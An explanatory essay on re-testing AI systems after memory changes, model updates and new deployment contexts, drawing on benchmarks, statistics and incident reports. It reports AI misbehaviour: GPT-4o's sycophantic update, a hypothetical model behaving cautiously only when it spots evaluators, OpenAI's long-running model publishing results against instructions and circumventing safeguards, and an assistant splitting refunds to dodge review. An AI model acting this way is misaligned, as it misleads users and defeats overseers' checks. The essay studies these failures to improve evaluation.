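More recent tests use language-model agents. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark from Meta in which an agent works on a simulated smartphone with 12 apps, including email, a calendar and shopping. The simulation's clock keeps running while the model thinks, and messages arrive whether or not the agent is ready. A checker compares every action that changes something on the phone with those specified by human annotators. Its verdicts agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 test runs.

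In one of the adaptability tasks, the user has arranged to view a property with a friend and wants the agent to update the calendar if the friend suggests another property or time. Claude 4 Sonnet with extended reasoning had the best adaptability score, 42.1%, and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort scored 40.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5 completed 69.2% of the tasks that required only a long series of actions.

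The instruction in that example already specifies what might change and how to respond, and the phone notifies the agent of important events. The task therefore tests whether an agent notices an expected event and revises its plan, which is easier than working out an unannounced rule. Gaia2's noise tasks come closer to testing how an agent handles surprises, because they make tools fail at random, change tools' input formats, and add distractions such as spam. GPT-5 scored highest on these, at 35.4%. Both kinds of task give only a pass or fail at the end, so neither produces a recovery curve.

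Gaia2 does show that slow responses can make a system fail. On tasks with deadlines, GPT-5 at high effort scored 0%, but it scored 34.4% when Froger and colleagues stopped counting the time it spent generating answers. It could often find the right action, but too late. A refund assistant rarely has to act within minutes, though an agent that orders taxis might.

These scores are old for this field and don't indicate how the models of late 2026 would do. In June 2026, Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* had no entry later than September 2025, and all its scores were self-reported.

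### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a system learns an environment it has never seen. The environments are small turn-based games without instructions, so the system has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. Because the system has no earlier period in a familiar environment, the benchmark can't measure a drop in performance or a recovery. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the organisation first had about 500 members of the public play the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, and a system that needs more actions counts as less efficient.

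In July 2026, the highest score was 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations instead of losing the early parts.

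| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had already examined the problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but the harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that explanation, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra also support it.

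Comparisons that ignore the harness are misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which TNW itself had printed. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. But the article's headline overstates the harness's role. With similar memory settings, Sol reached only 38.3%, though on a different set of games, so the model also seems to matter a great deal.

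Both columns of the table describe the same trained network. They differ in how much of its own experience the network can still use on the next move, so the system as a whole, not the model alone, learns the games efficiently.

The shop can test whether its assistant's adjustment depends on its notes by repeating the ten-block experiment and deleting the notes after every block. If the assistant that recovered before stays at about 88, the notes were responsible for its recovery. In that case, the assistant would lose the new rule if an engineer cleared the notes, but would keep it if the shop replaced the model and the new one could use the same notes. The test copy has to store and trim notes exactly as the live system does, or the shop will measure a recovery that doesn't happen for customers.

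### When the system that passed no longer exists

The memory that lets the assistant recover from a change can also alter the assistant after its evaluation. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers a stronger version of this problem, in which a model's weights change as people use it. Its example is a hypothetical coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then keeps learning from users for six months.

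In one scenario, the coding assistant learns how to exploit software flaws from security researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons, so the original test of its capabilities no longer reflects what it can do. In another, users who object to a refusal usually have a good reason, so the assistant learns to give in, and its refusals weaken without anyone attacking it. It might also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that evaluators ask and become more cautious only when it sees them.

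These scenarios are hypothetical, and the Initiative thinks continual learning on this scale is still some way off for the most advanced models. The L2M results are measurements of systems changing as they learn, but they come from games and simulators. *Reliability of AI Agents*, which studied a deployed agent whose performance shifted between recorded releases, found the kind of pattern that continual learning would produce, but other causes could also produce it.

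The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative leaves out memory and document retrieval because they don't alter the weights and someone can delete a harmful document. Being able to delete it makes the repair easier, but the shop still has to discover the problem. Suppose several customers complain about refusals and turn out to have had late deliveries. The assistant saves a note that customers who complain are usually right, and starts approving day-20 requests whenever someone objects. It no longer behaves as it did when it passed the evaluation, even though no engineer has changed the model or the prompt.

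Regular retesting can miss a slow decline if each check compares the system only with its previous version. If the shop accepts a loss of up to one point each month, the assistant can pass all 12 checks and end the year 12 points worse. Lonkar therefore compares every update with a fixed earlier version on the abilities the owner wants to protect, and with the current version only to see whether the update performs better on the main task. If the owner later adopts a new reference version, they have to test it directly against the old one, and the losses permitted at each replacement add up.

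Testing can change a system that learns. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that a model under continuous evaluation might learn to pass the tests instead of learning to be safe. L2M avoided this by freezing its systems during evaluation blocks. The shop can do much the same by copying the assistant with all its current notes, running the 40 matched pairs and the two kinds of customer protest on the copy, and comparing the results with those of the version it first approved. It should then delete the copy so that nothing the assistant wrote during the test reaches the live system.

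## Test after a model update

For the model replacement, the shop only needs to show that the new version is no worse than the old one. The shop should run both versions on the same cases and compare the results case by case, because an average can hide new errors.

Everything except the model has to stay fixed. Both versions should use the 14-day policy page, the same prompt and the same tools. Otherwise, a difference in results could come from an edited prompt rather than the model update.

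1. Choose a regression set and keep it fixed. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, suggests 50 to 200 cases that cover each main use and the known kinds of failure, which is few enough to rerun after every change.
2. Run the old version on the set twice, to see how many outcomes change when nothing else does.
3. Run the new version on the set and list every case whose outcome changed.
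4. Run both versions on fresh cases that nobody has used to tune the prompt, such as last week's requests.
5. Read every changed case, including the improvements, and decide whether the cause is the model, chance, the grader or a mistake in the required decision.

The same steps work for a new prompt. Commey added generic rules to the prompt of Qwen 2.5, a small open-weight model that had to answer questions from documents and cite them properly. The model went from passing 26 of 30 cases to passing 9, although stricter instructions about output format had improved its results on a different task. The test is small, and its 30 cases were expanded from a few handwritten ones, but a drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

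### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) used the term for image classifiers, and other researchers have since applied it to language models. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) gives an example from an update of Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. A teacher has five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday. Each class has 15 students, who each pay $15. The old model gave the correct weekly total of $7,425, but the new one answered $2,925, which is the total if the five weekday classes are counted once instead of for each of the five days.

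Suppose the shop has 1,000 cases and the update raises accuracy from 90% to 92%.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 850 | 50 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 30 |

The net gain of 20 cases comes from 70 repairs and 50 new failures. Sheng and Lu divide the new failures by the cases the old version got right, which gives a negative flip rate of 5.6% (50/900). *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) divides by all cases, for a rate of 5% (50/1,000). Anyone comparing published rates has to check which denominator the researchers used.

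McNemar's test, a standard statistical test for paired results, shows whether the repairs outnumber the new failures by more than chance would explain. It ignores the 880 cases that didn't change, since they favour neither version. If the update made no difference on average, each of the other 120 would be equally likely to be a repair or a new failure, like the toss of a coin. With b repairs and c new failures, the test statistic is

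χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (70 − 50)² / 120 ≈ 3.33

The result is below 3.84, the conventional threshold for significance at the 5% level. A gap this large would occur by chance 7% or 8% of the time, depending on which form of the test the shop uses. If the update had repaired 20 failures and caused no new ones, accuracy would also have risen from 90% to 92%, but such a one-sided result would occur by chance only about twice in a million times.

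The result is fairly good for the shop's question of whether the new version is worse. The 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from about −0.1 to +4.1 points, which nearly rules out a decline on average. But the test doesn't measure how serious the 50 new failures are. With 60 repairs and 60 new failures, the statistic would be zero and the average unchanged, although the assistant would mishandle 60 requests it used to get right. If 40 of those were claims for faulty goods, the shop would probably want to keep the old model for such claims until someone had fixed the problem.

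Sheng and Lu tried to predict which cases will flip, so that a system could send the risky ones to a person or back to the old model. They compared signals such as the new model's confidence in its answer and the difference between the probabilities the two models assign to the same text. Confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, and comparisons between the models helped more often with harder mathematics and code. No signal was best for every task or every update. Their models had only seven to nine billion parameters. Most of the signals also require access to a model's internal workings, which a company that buys access to a commercial model doesn't have, so it will have to find the flips by testing.

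### Run the old version against itself

Some results change between runs even when the system has not been updated. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), 221 of 4,116 results (5.37%) changed between two runs of the same models on the same queries. The number of changes ranged from none for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 32 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. At the average rate, about 54 of the shop's 1,000 cases would change without any update. If half of those changed from pass to fail, chance could account for about 27 of the 50 new failures.

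McNemar's test allows for random changes that affect each case separately. These add about equally to both sides, which makes a real difference harder to detect. But the test doesn't allow for a problem that affects a whole run. If the model provider's servers had trouble while the shop was testing the new version, many cases could fail together, and the shop would blame the update. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* acknowledges that its two runs can't rule out such a problem. The shop can reduce the risk by alternating between the versions and repeating the comparison on different days.

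Repeated runs also reveal changes that a single comparison misses. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) put 2,000 multiple-choice questions to old and new versions of two open-weight models, Llama and Qwen, ten times each. The update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 raised average accuracy by 1.6 points. Most questions showed no reliable change, and for more than half, scores were so close to the minimum or maximum that a change would have been hard to measure. Among the rest, 34% improved reliably and 28% got reliably worse. Llama got worse at physics, and Qwen got worse at law.

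Cacioli then compared a single run of each version, with the models always choosing their most probable answer. This comparison missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those that hadn't. Rerunning only the 120 changed cases would therefore help the shop discard false alarms, but it wouldn't find a request that the assistant used to get right every time and now gets right six times in ten. The shop has to repeat the whole set to find those. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives another reason to repeat the whole set. It compared pairs of models on the same questions and found that variation in each model's answers to the same question usually added more noise than the choice of questions did.

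The grader can also add variation. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that when language models judge other models' answers, their verdicts vary between reruns even if the judge's version is fixed. The program that checks the shop's refund decisions doesn't have this problem. If the shop also uses a model to rate politeness, it should have that model grade the same saved answers twice.

### Lost ability or changed habit

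Once the shop has allowed for chance, it has to work out what the remaining changes mean. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple drift statistic for choosing which cases to inspect:

D = P(g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x))

Here g is the type of outcome that a version chooses for request x, such as approving a refund, declining it or passing it to staff. If the shop's 1,000 cases allow only approval or refusal, D is 12%, because the decision changed in 120 of them. Calculating D doesn't require knowing the correct decisions, so the shop can also use it on new, unlabelled requests. Abbas and colleagues stress that a value above zero is not necessarily a failure, because an update may improve decisions. D also misses changes in content when the type of outcome stays the same. For example, D is zero if the new version approves exactly the same refunds but starts promising free return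 postage.

An early dispute about ChatGPT shows how easily evaluators can misread a changed outcome. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The original study asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, a result Scientific American reported in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

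All 500 numbers in that test were prime, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They tested the same versions on 500 composite numbers, which are products of smaller numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered that a number was prime, and the June version almost always answered that it was composite. In most cases, neither version actually checked for divisors. The default answer had changed, and testing only primes made this look like a lost ability.

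Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy fell by less, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The March version still looks considerably better, since it got about 70% of the composite numbers right. But the researchers drew these at random from the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which are even or end in 5. Someone who called those composite and every other number prime would score about 84% on the whole test. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed numbers with small factors for this reason. The matching score doesn't prove that GPT-4 used this shortcut, but the revised figures don't show that it could test for primes either.

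The two sides also disagreed about code. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10%, because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks despite an instruction to return only code. After Chen and colleagues removed the marks, 70% of the June version's programs passed the tests, compared with 52% of the earlier version's. The new version wrote better programs, but software that ran its answers directly would have broken. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such changes in behaviour can harm users as much as a loss of ability.

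Like the matched pairs, the shop's regression set should include requests that call for approval as well as ones that call for refusal. When a refund fails, an engineer should check whether the new model made the wrong decision or sent the right one in a format the refund tool couldn't read.

Chen's team also found that 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to a set of opinion questions changed between March and June. To check how much of this was chance, they ran each version twice. The two March runs disagreed on 2.8% of answers and the two June runs on 7.0%, so chance couldn't explain most of the change.

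### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Comparing case by case helps only if some cases involve the behaviour that changed. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update was sycophantic, but no test in its release process measured sycophancy. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of how it came to release the update.

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. For each one, engineers tested many small training changes separately and then combined them into a single model. Part of the training was reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals scored the model's answers.

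OpenAI's April update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and more recent data, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The ratings probably increased the sycophancy, since users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

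Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which use prepared questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert staff who talked to the model thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not identify sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users.

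OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. It began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering users, reinforcing their doubts and anger, and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

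Of the five explanations for a pass, this case best fits the one in which the tests did not cover what had changed. The A/B test is a partial exception, because its users did receive sycophantic answers. But its measures included thumbs-up ratings, and OpenAI had also used such ratings as a reward in training, so a model that had learned to win approval would be expected to score well on them.

Willison (2025), commenting on *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule its expert testers. The criticism is fair, but OpenAI doesn't say how many earlier updates had also felt slightly off to testers and turned out fine, so it's hard to know how much weight such impressions deserve in general. The shop could treat them as a reason for further testing. If staff find the new assistant oddly eager to please,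 they can run the customer-protest cases on both versions before deciding.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. In the longer account, the company promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It would treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It planned an optional early testing phase for some releases and said it would announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations. A sycophancy evaluation needs some care because, as the tests of rational updating showed, a model can also pass by refusing to change any answer.

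### Failures outside the model

A system can get worse while its model stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how three faults in the software and servers that run Claude caused it to give some users poor answers in August and early September 2025.

From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of requests, but after a routine change in how traffic was distributed on 29 August, the share reached 16% in the worst hour. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have later requests go there too, so some people had a much worse experience than others. On 25 August, Anthropic introduced two more faults. One made Claude occasionally produce unlikely text, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The other exposed a bug that could remove the most probable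 next word from consideration.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic also admitted relying too heavily on noisy evaluations. Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to have no common cause. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that would have helped them.

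The routing fault affected so few requests that this alone would have made it hard to find. If 0.8% of requests are affected at random, a run of 200 test cases will include an average of 1.6 of them and has a 20% chance of including none. Even if every affected request failed, accuracy would fall by less than one percentage point. In response, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, added checks for unexpected characters, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users.

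A similar problem occurred in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three product changes had made the assistant worse.

| Change | Effect | What testing showed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March: default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Users found the assistant less intelligent | Slightly worse results and much shorter waits, which Anthropic accepted |
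| 26 March: old reasoning cleared after an hour's inactivity | A bug kept clearing it on every later turn, so the assistant became forgetful | Code reviews, automated tests and staff use all missed the bug |
| 16 April: prompt told the model to write less | Coding quality fell | Several weeks of tests found no regression, and a broader set later found a 3% drop |

The evaluations had shown that lower reasoning effort made the model perform worse, and the mistake was to think that users would accept this. The memory bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce, one of which hid the bug in most command-line sessions. In the shop, a similar bug could affect a customer who starts a refund request, goes to lunch and comes back, and the tests would miss it if every test conversation ran without a break.

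Anthropic found the effect of the new prompt by removing lines one at a time and running a wider range of evaluations. A drop of this size is easy to miss in a small test. If the drop is three percentage points, it amounts to six of the shop's 200 cases. If those six were the net result of 11 new failures and 5 repairs, McNemar's statistic would be only 2.25. Anthropic said it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every prompt change, continue testing prompts line by line, and have more staff use the exact version customers receive.

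### One name, two dates

The model can also change while its name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to people who show signs of delusional or conspiratorial thinking. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user in 14 conversations of 20 turns each. Graders rated the strength of negative behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion or flattering the user, and of positive ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help.

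The team compared its early October 2025 results for ChatGPT-5 with mid-August results on the same 14 opening prompts. Both tests used the same API, the connection that lets software send requests to the model. Negative behaviours outweighed positive ones by roughly ten to one in August, and the ratio was roughly reversed in October.

With 14 conversations per test, the exact ratios are uncertain, and the two sets of tests came from separate projects. But ChatGPT-4o's results stayed about the same between the two dates, which makes a difference in testing method a less likely explanation. The API name also ended in "latest", and according to OpenAI's documentation it pointed to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT was using at the time. A shop that uses such a name can receive a new model without changing anything itself. Where the provider offers a dated version, the shop should use it and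 record the version with every result.

Kirgis and colleagues also tested both models through the ordinary chat window, and this changed the apparent size of the improvement between them.

| Average strength of negative behaviours | ChatGPT-4o | ChatGPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Through the API | 12.70 | 1.95 |
| In the chat window | 7.40 | 2.26 |

Judging by the API results, negative behaviours fell to less than a sixth of their former level with the newer model. In the chat window, which most people use, they fell to a little under a third. The two human graders agreed only moderately on individual turns, but the main results were the same with either grader. The shop should therefore compare its old and new models through its own website's chat window, with the same prompt, tools and filters that customers get.

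## Test after a move to a new deployment context

The shop may also give the assistant a new job while its model, prompt and tools stay the same. So far, staff have reviewed every large refund before the shop pays it. Suppose the manager now wants the assistant to issue large refunds by itself. It decides 97% of these requests correctly, and staff catch nine in ten of its mistakes. In a year with 2,000 such requests, customers would get 6 wrong decisions with the review and 60 without it, although the assistant would behave as before and still score 97% on the same test.

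### Testing in the new setting

The five-field comparison shows what changes with a new site, a new task or more autonomy. The shop then has to test the system as it will run in the new context, which takes four steps.

1. Freeze the whole configuration. This includes the model version, prompt, policy page, refund tool, any amount above which a person takes over, and that person's instructions. Singapore AISI recommends reaching the system the way users do and reproducing its memory, filters and tool connections, in a copy that cannot affect live services.
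2. Draw cases from the new setting by a written rule, such as "every large refund request received from March to May". Without a rule, staff may leave out the messy requests. If some cases have to be excluded, the shop should report how many and why.
3. Score the outcome that matters in the new setting. Here, that is money wrongly paid or withheld when nobody checks the decision.
4. Separate the cases for development from those for confirmation. Engineers can study the March and April requests and adjust the assistant, then freeze it again and run it on the May requests.

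Splitting the requests by date is usually better than splitting them at random, because the assistant will face requests that arrive after the engineers finish. If the engineers use failures from May to repair the assistant, the shop needs to confirm the repair on requests from June.

The shop can't use its record of completed refunds alone to estimate what would happen without review, because the record contains the decisions after staff corrected them. The shop needs the assistant's original decisions, or it has to run the requests through the assistant again.

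### A sepsis model in different hospitals

Hospitals have faced the same problem with software that warns of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages organs and can be fatal. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released its first Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a risk score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold.

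Epic reported an area under the curve (AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the threshold used in the study, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

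The two evaluations differed in method as well as hospital. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official quality measures and removed scores that came after a clinician had intervened. The fall in AUROC therefore doesn't measure the effect of the new site alone. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study.

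The Michigan definition seems more useful to a hospital deciding whether to use the alerts, because a warning adds little when doctors are already treating the patient. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model identified only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time.

The first model's performance also varied by hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports worse performance at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients, and more patients with several conditions.

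The deployment context can also change at a hospital that has used the same model for years. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts three weeks before and three weeks after the first COVID-19 cases. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, although the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many.

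Part of the increase in the alert rate came from hospitals cancelling planned operations, which removed many of the healthier patients. But even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would make a rate of only 14%. The rest of the increase must have come from changes in who the patients were or how ill they were. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so the additional alerts could have been correct. Counting alerts showed that something had changed, but testing whether the model still worked would have required a sample of the new patients with known outcomes.

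Epic released a second version in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, hospitals train this version locally, using a standard clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Each system had tuned the model on past patients, and the researchers evaluated it on separate patients who came after it went live. To compare the sites, they found the score at which the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

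| Health system | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients with sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded from the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

Epic's own AUROC for the new version was 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the developer's figures were a reasonable guide. However, the alert thresholds did not transfer between hospitals. At Michigan, a threshold of 37 would catch fewer than 60% of cases, while at Emory a threshold of 14 would produce many more alerts than the hospital needs to catch 60% of cases.

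The last column also matters because the researchers excluded 30% of the sepsis cases. On Epic's advice, they left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, since the model's early scores are unreliable without one. If those patients count as missed, the model catches about 42% of Michigan's cases (60% of the remaining 70%). A hospital that knew only the 60% sensitivity would overestimate how many cases the model catches.

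An alert can prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate. This is another weakness of the study and is hard to avoid, but the effect was probably small because sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels at every site. The researchers did not examine whether the alerts saved lives.

### Waymo and the school buses in Austin

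Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, operates driverless taxis in Austin, Texas. State law requires vehicles to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and remain stopped. In a letter to Waymo dated 20 November 2025, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*, the city's school district, Austin ISD, counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo's taxis since the school year began, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a student was still in the road.

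*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes the defect. Some vehicles that had stopped or were stopping for a bus set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or retracted its stop arm. A vehicle has to stay stopped until the bus withdraws these signals, so a test that recorded only whether the vehicle stopped could have missed the defect.

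Waymo updated the software on 17 November and said it believed its vehicles now did better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In December it issued a formal recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update. It refused the district's request to stop driving during school travel hours.

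Five of the 19 violations in the district's letter came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place, although some of the five may have happened before the company finished installing the updates. By mid-January the total was 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Talk1370, a local radio station, reported that federal investigators had added another incident, from 25 March.

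These reports show that the update did not eliminate the problem, but it may have made it less common. The district counted five more violations in the eight weeks after its letter, compared with the 12 expected at the earlier rate. If violations occur independently and the rate had not changed, there would be five or fewer only about 2% of the time. But if school holidays took up three of those weeks, the expected number falls to between seven and eight, and there would be five or fewer about a quarter of the time. The comparison also needs the number of times a Waymo vehicle met a stopped bus, because the company might have driven more or less after the letter.

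Later in 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the fix had worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the agency found that most of the incidents had occurred after the update. Most of the incidents in the district's count to mid-January came before the update, so the agency is presumably including later incidents or other cities. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. If that covers 15 school weeks, the rule of three puts the rate of citations below 0.2 a week. This would be a large improvement if the vehicles met as many buses as before and the police still caught the violations.

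One of the incidents after the fix shows why the test has to cover more than the driving software. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo vehicle stopped for a bus on 12 January and prompted a remote human assistant in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the vehicle drove past while the stop arms were still out. The board has not yet determined the cause, but a test of the software with an assistant who always answered correctly could not have revealed this failure. In Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy's *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), which argues for continued audits after release, this would fall under an operational audit, which covers the infrastructure around a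 model and how the parts work together.

Five human drivers passed the same bus, so "better than human drivers" may be a low standard. Averages also hide a difference in how people and vehicles respond to a penalty. Pickford, a school district official, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that ticketed drivers tend not to reoffend, but "the Waymos were not learning". Waymo paid each ticket on time, but the software does not change until an engineer acts on the fine. Until then, every vehicle running that version can make the same mistake, although a successful update can correct them all at once.

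In December, after announcing the fix, Waymo collected data on the district's buses, apparently to help its vehicles recognise them. Under the four steps, Waymo would do that work earlier. It would develop the fix on some local buses and streets, then confirm it on others before claiming that it worked in Austin.

### OpenAI's long-running model

Giving a system more autonomy often means giving it longer tasks, and evaluations made for short tasks may miss what happens in long ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. When a limited group of staff used the model under monitoring, it showed some unwanted behaviour that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured. In one case, it published its results openly despite instructions to share them only in an internal channel. OpenAI paused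 access after incidents like this.

Earlier models would stop and return to the user when they met a restriction, but the new model often kept trying. A long task also gives a model more opportunities to do something unwanted. Suppose the chance is one in 2,000 at each step. The behaviour would then appear in 0.5% of ten-step tests and 63% of 2,000-step tasks.

If the risk were the same at every step, testers could make up for the shortness of their tests by running more of them, because 200 ten-step tests contain as many steps as one 2,000-step task. But OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, so the risk may increase as a task goes on. Testers can't find out what a model does at step 1,000 by running more ten-step tests.

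Tests that score actions one at a time can also miss problems. OpenAI found that each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. In the shop, an assistant with more autonomy might split one refund into several, each below the amount that requires review. A grader that checked each payment separately would find nothing wrong, so the shop would have to score the total refunded on the order.

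OpenAI used the incidents to write new evaluations. It also trained the model to remember instructions for longer, added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it, and made it easier for users to inspect long sessions. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access, and by 20 July it had observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards in several weeks.

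The replay is good evidence that OpenAI improved its handling of known problems. But those incidents had guided the repairs, so in the terms of the four steps they were development cases. OpenAI acknowledges that a replayed run may not repeat the original action, because the model's behaviour varies and the reconstruction is imperfect. A replay might therefore show no problem because the model happened to act differently, not because the safeguards improved. Replaying each situation several times with both the old and new safeguards would help to separate these explanations.

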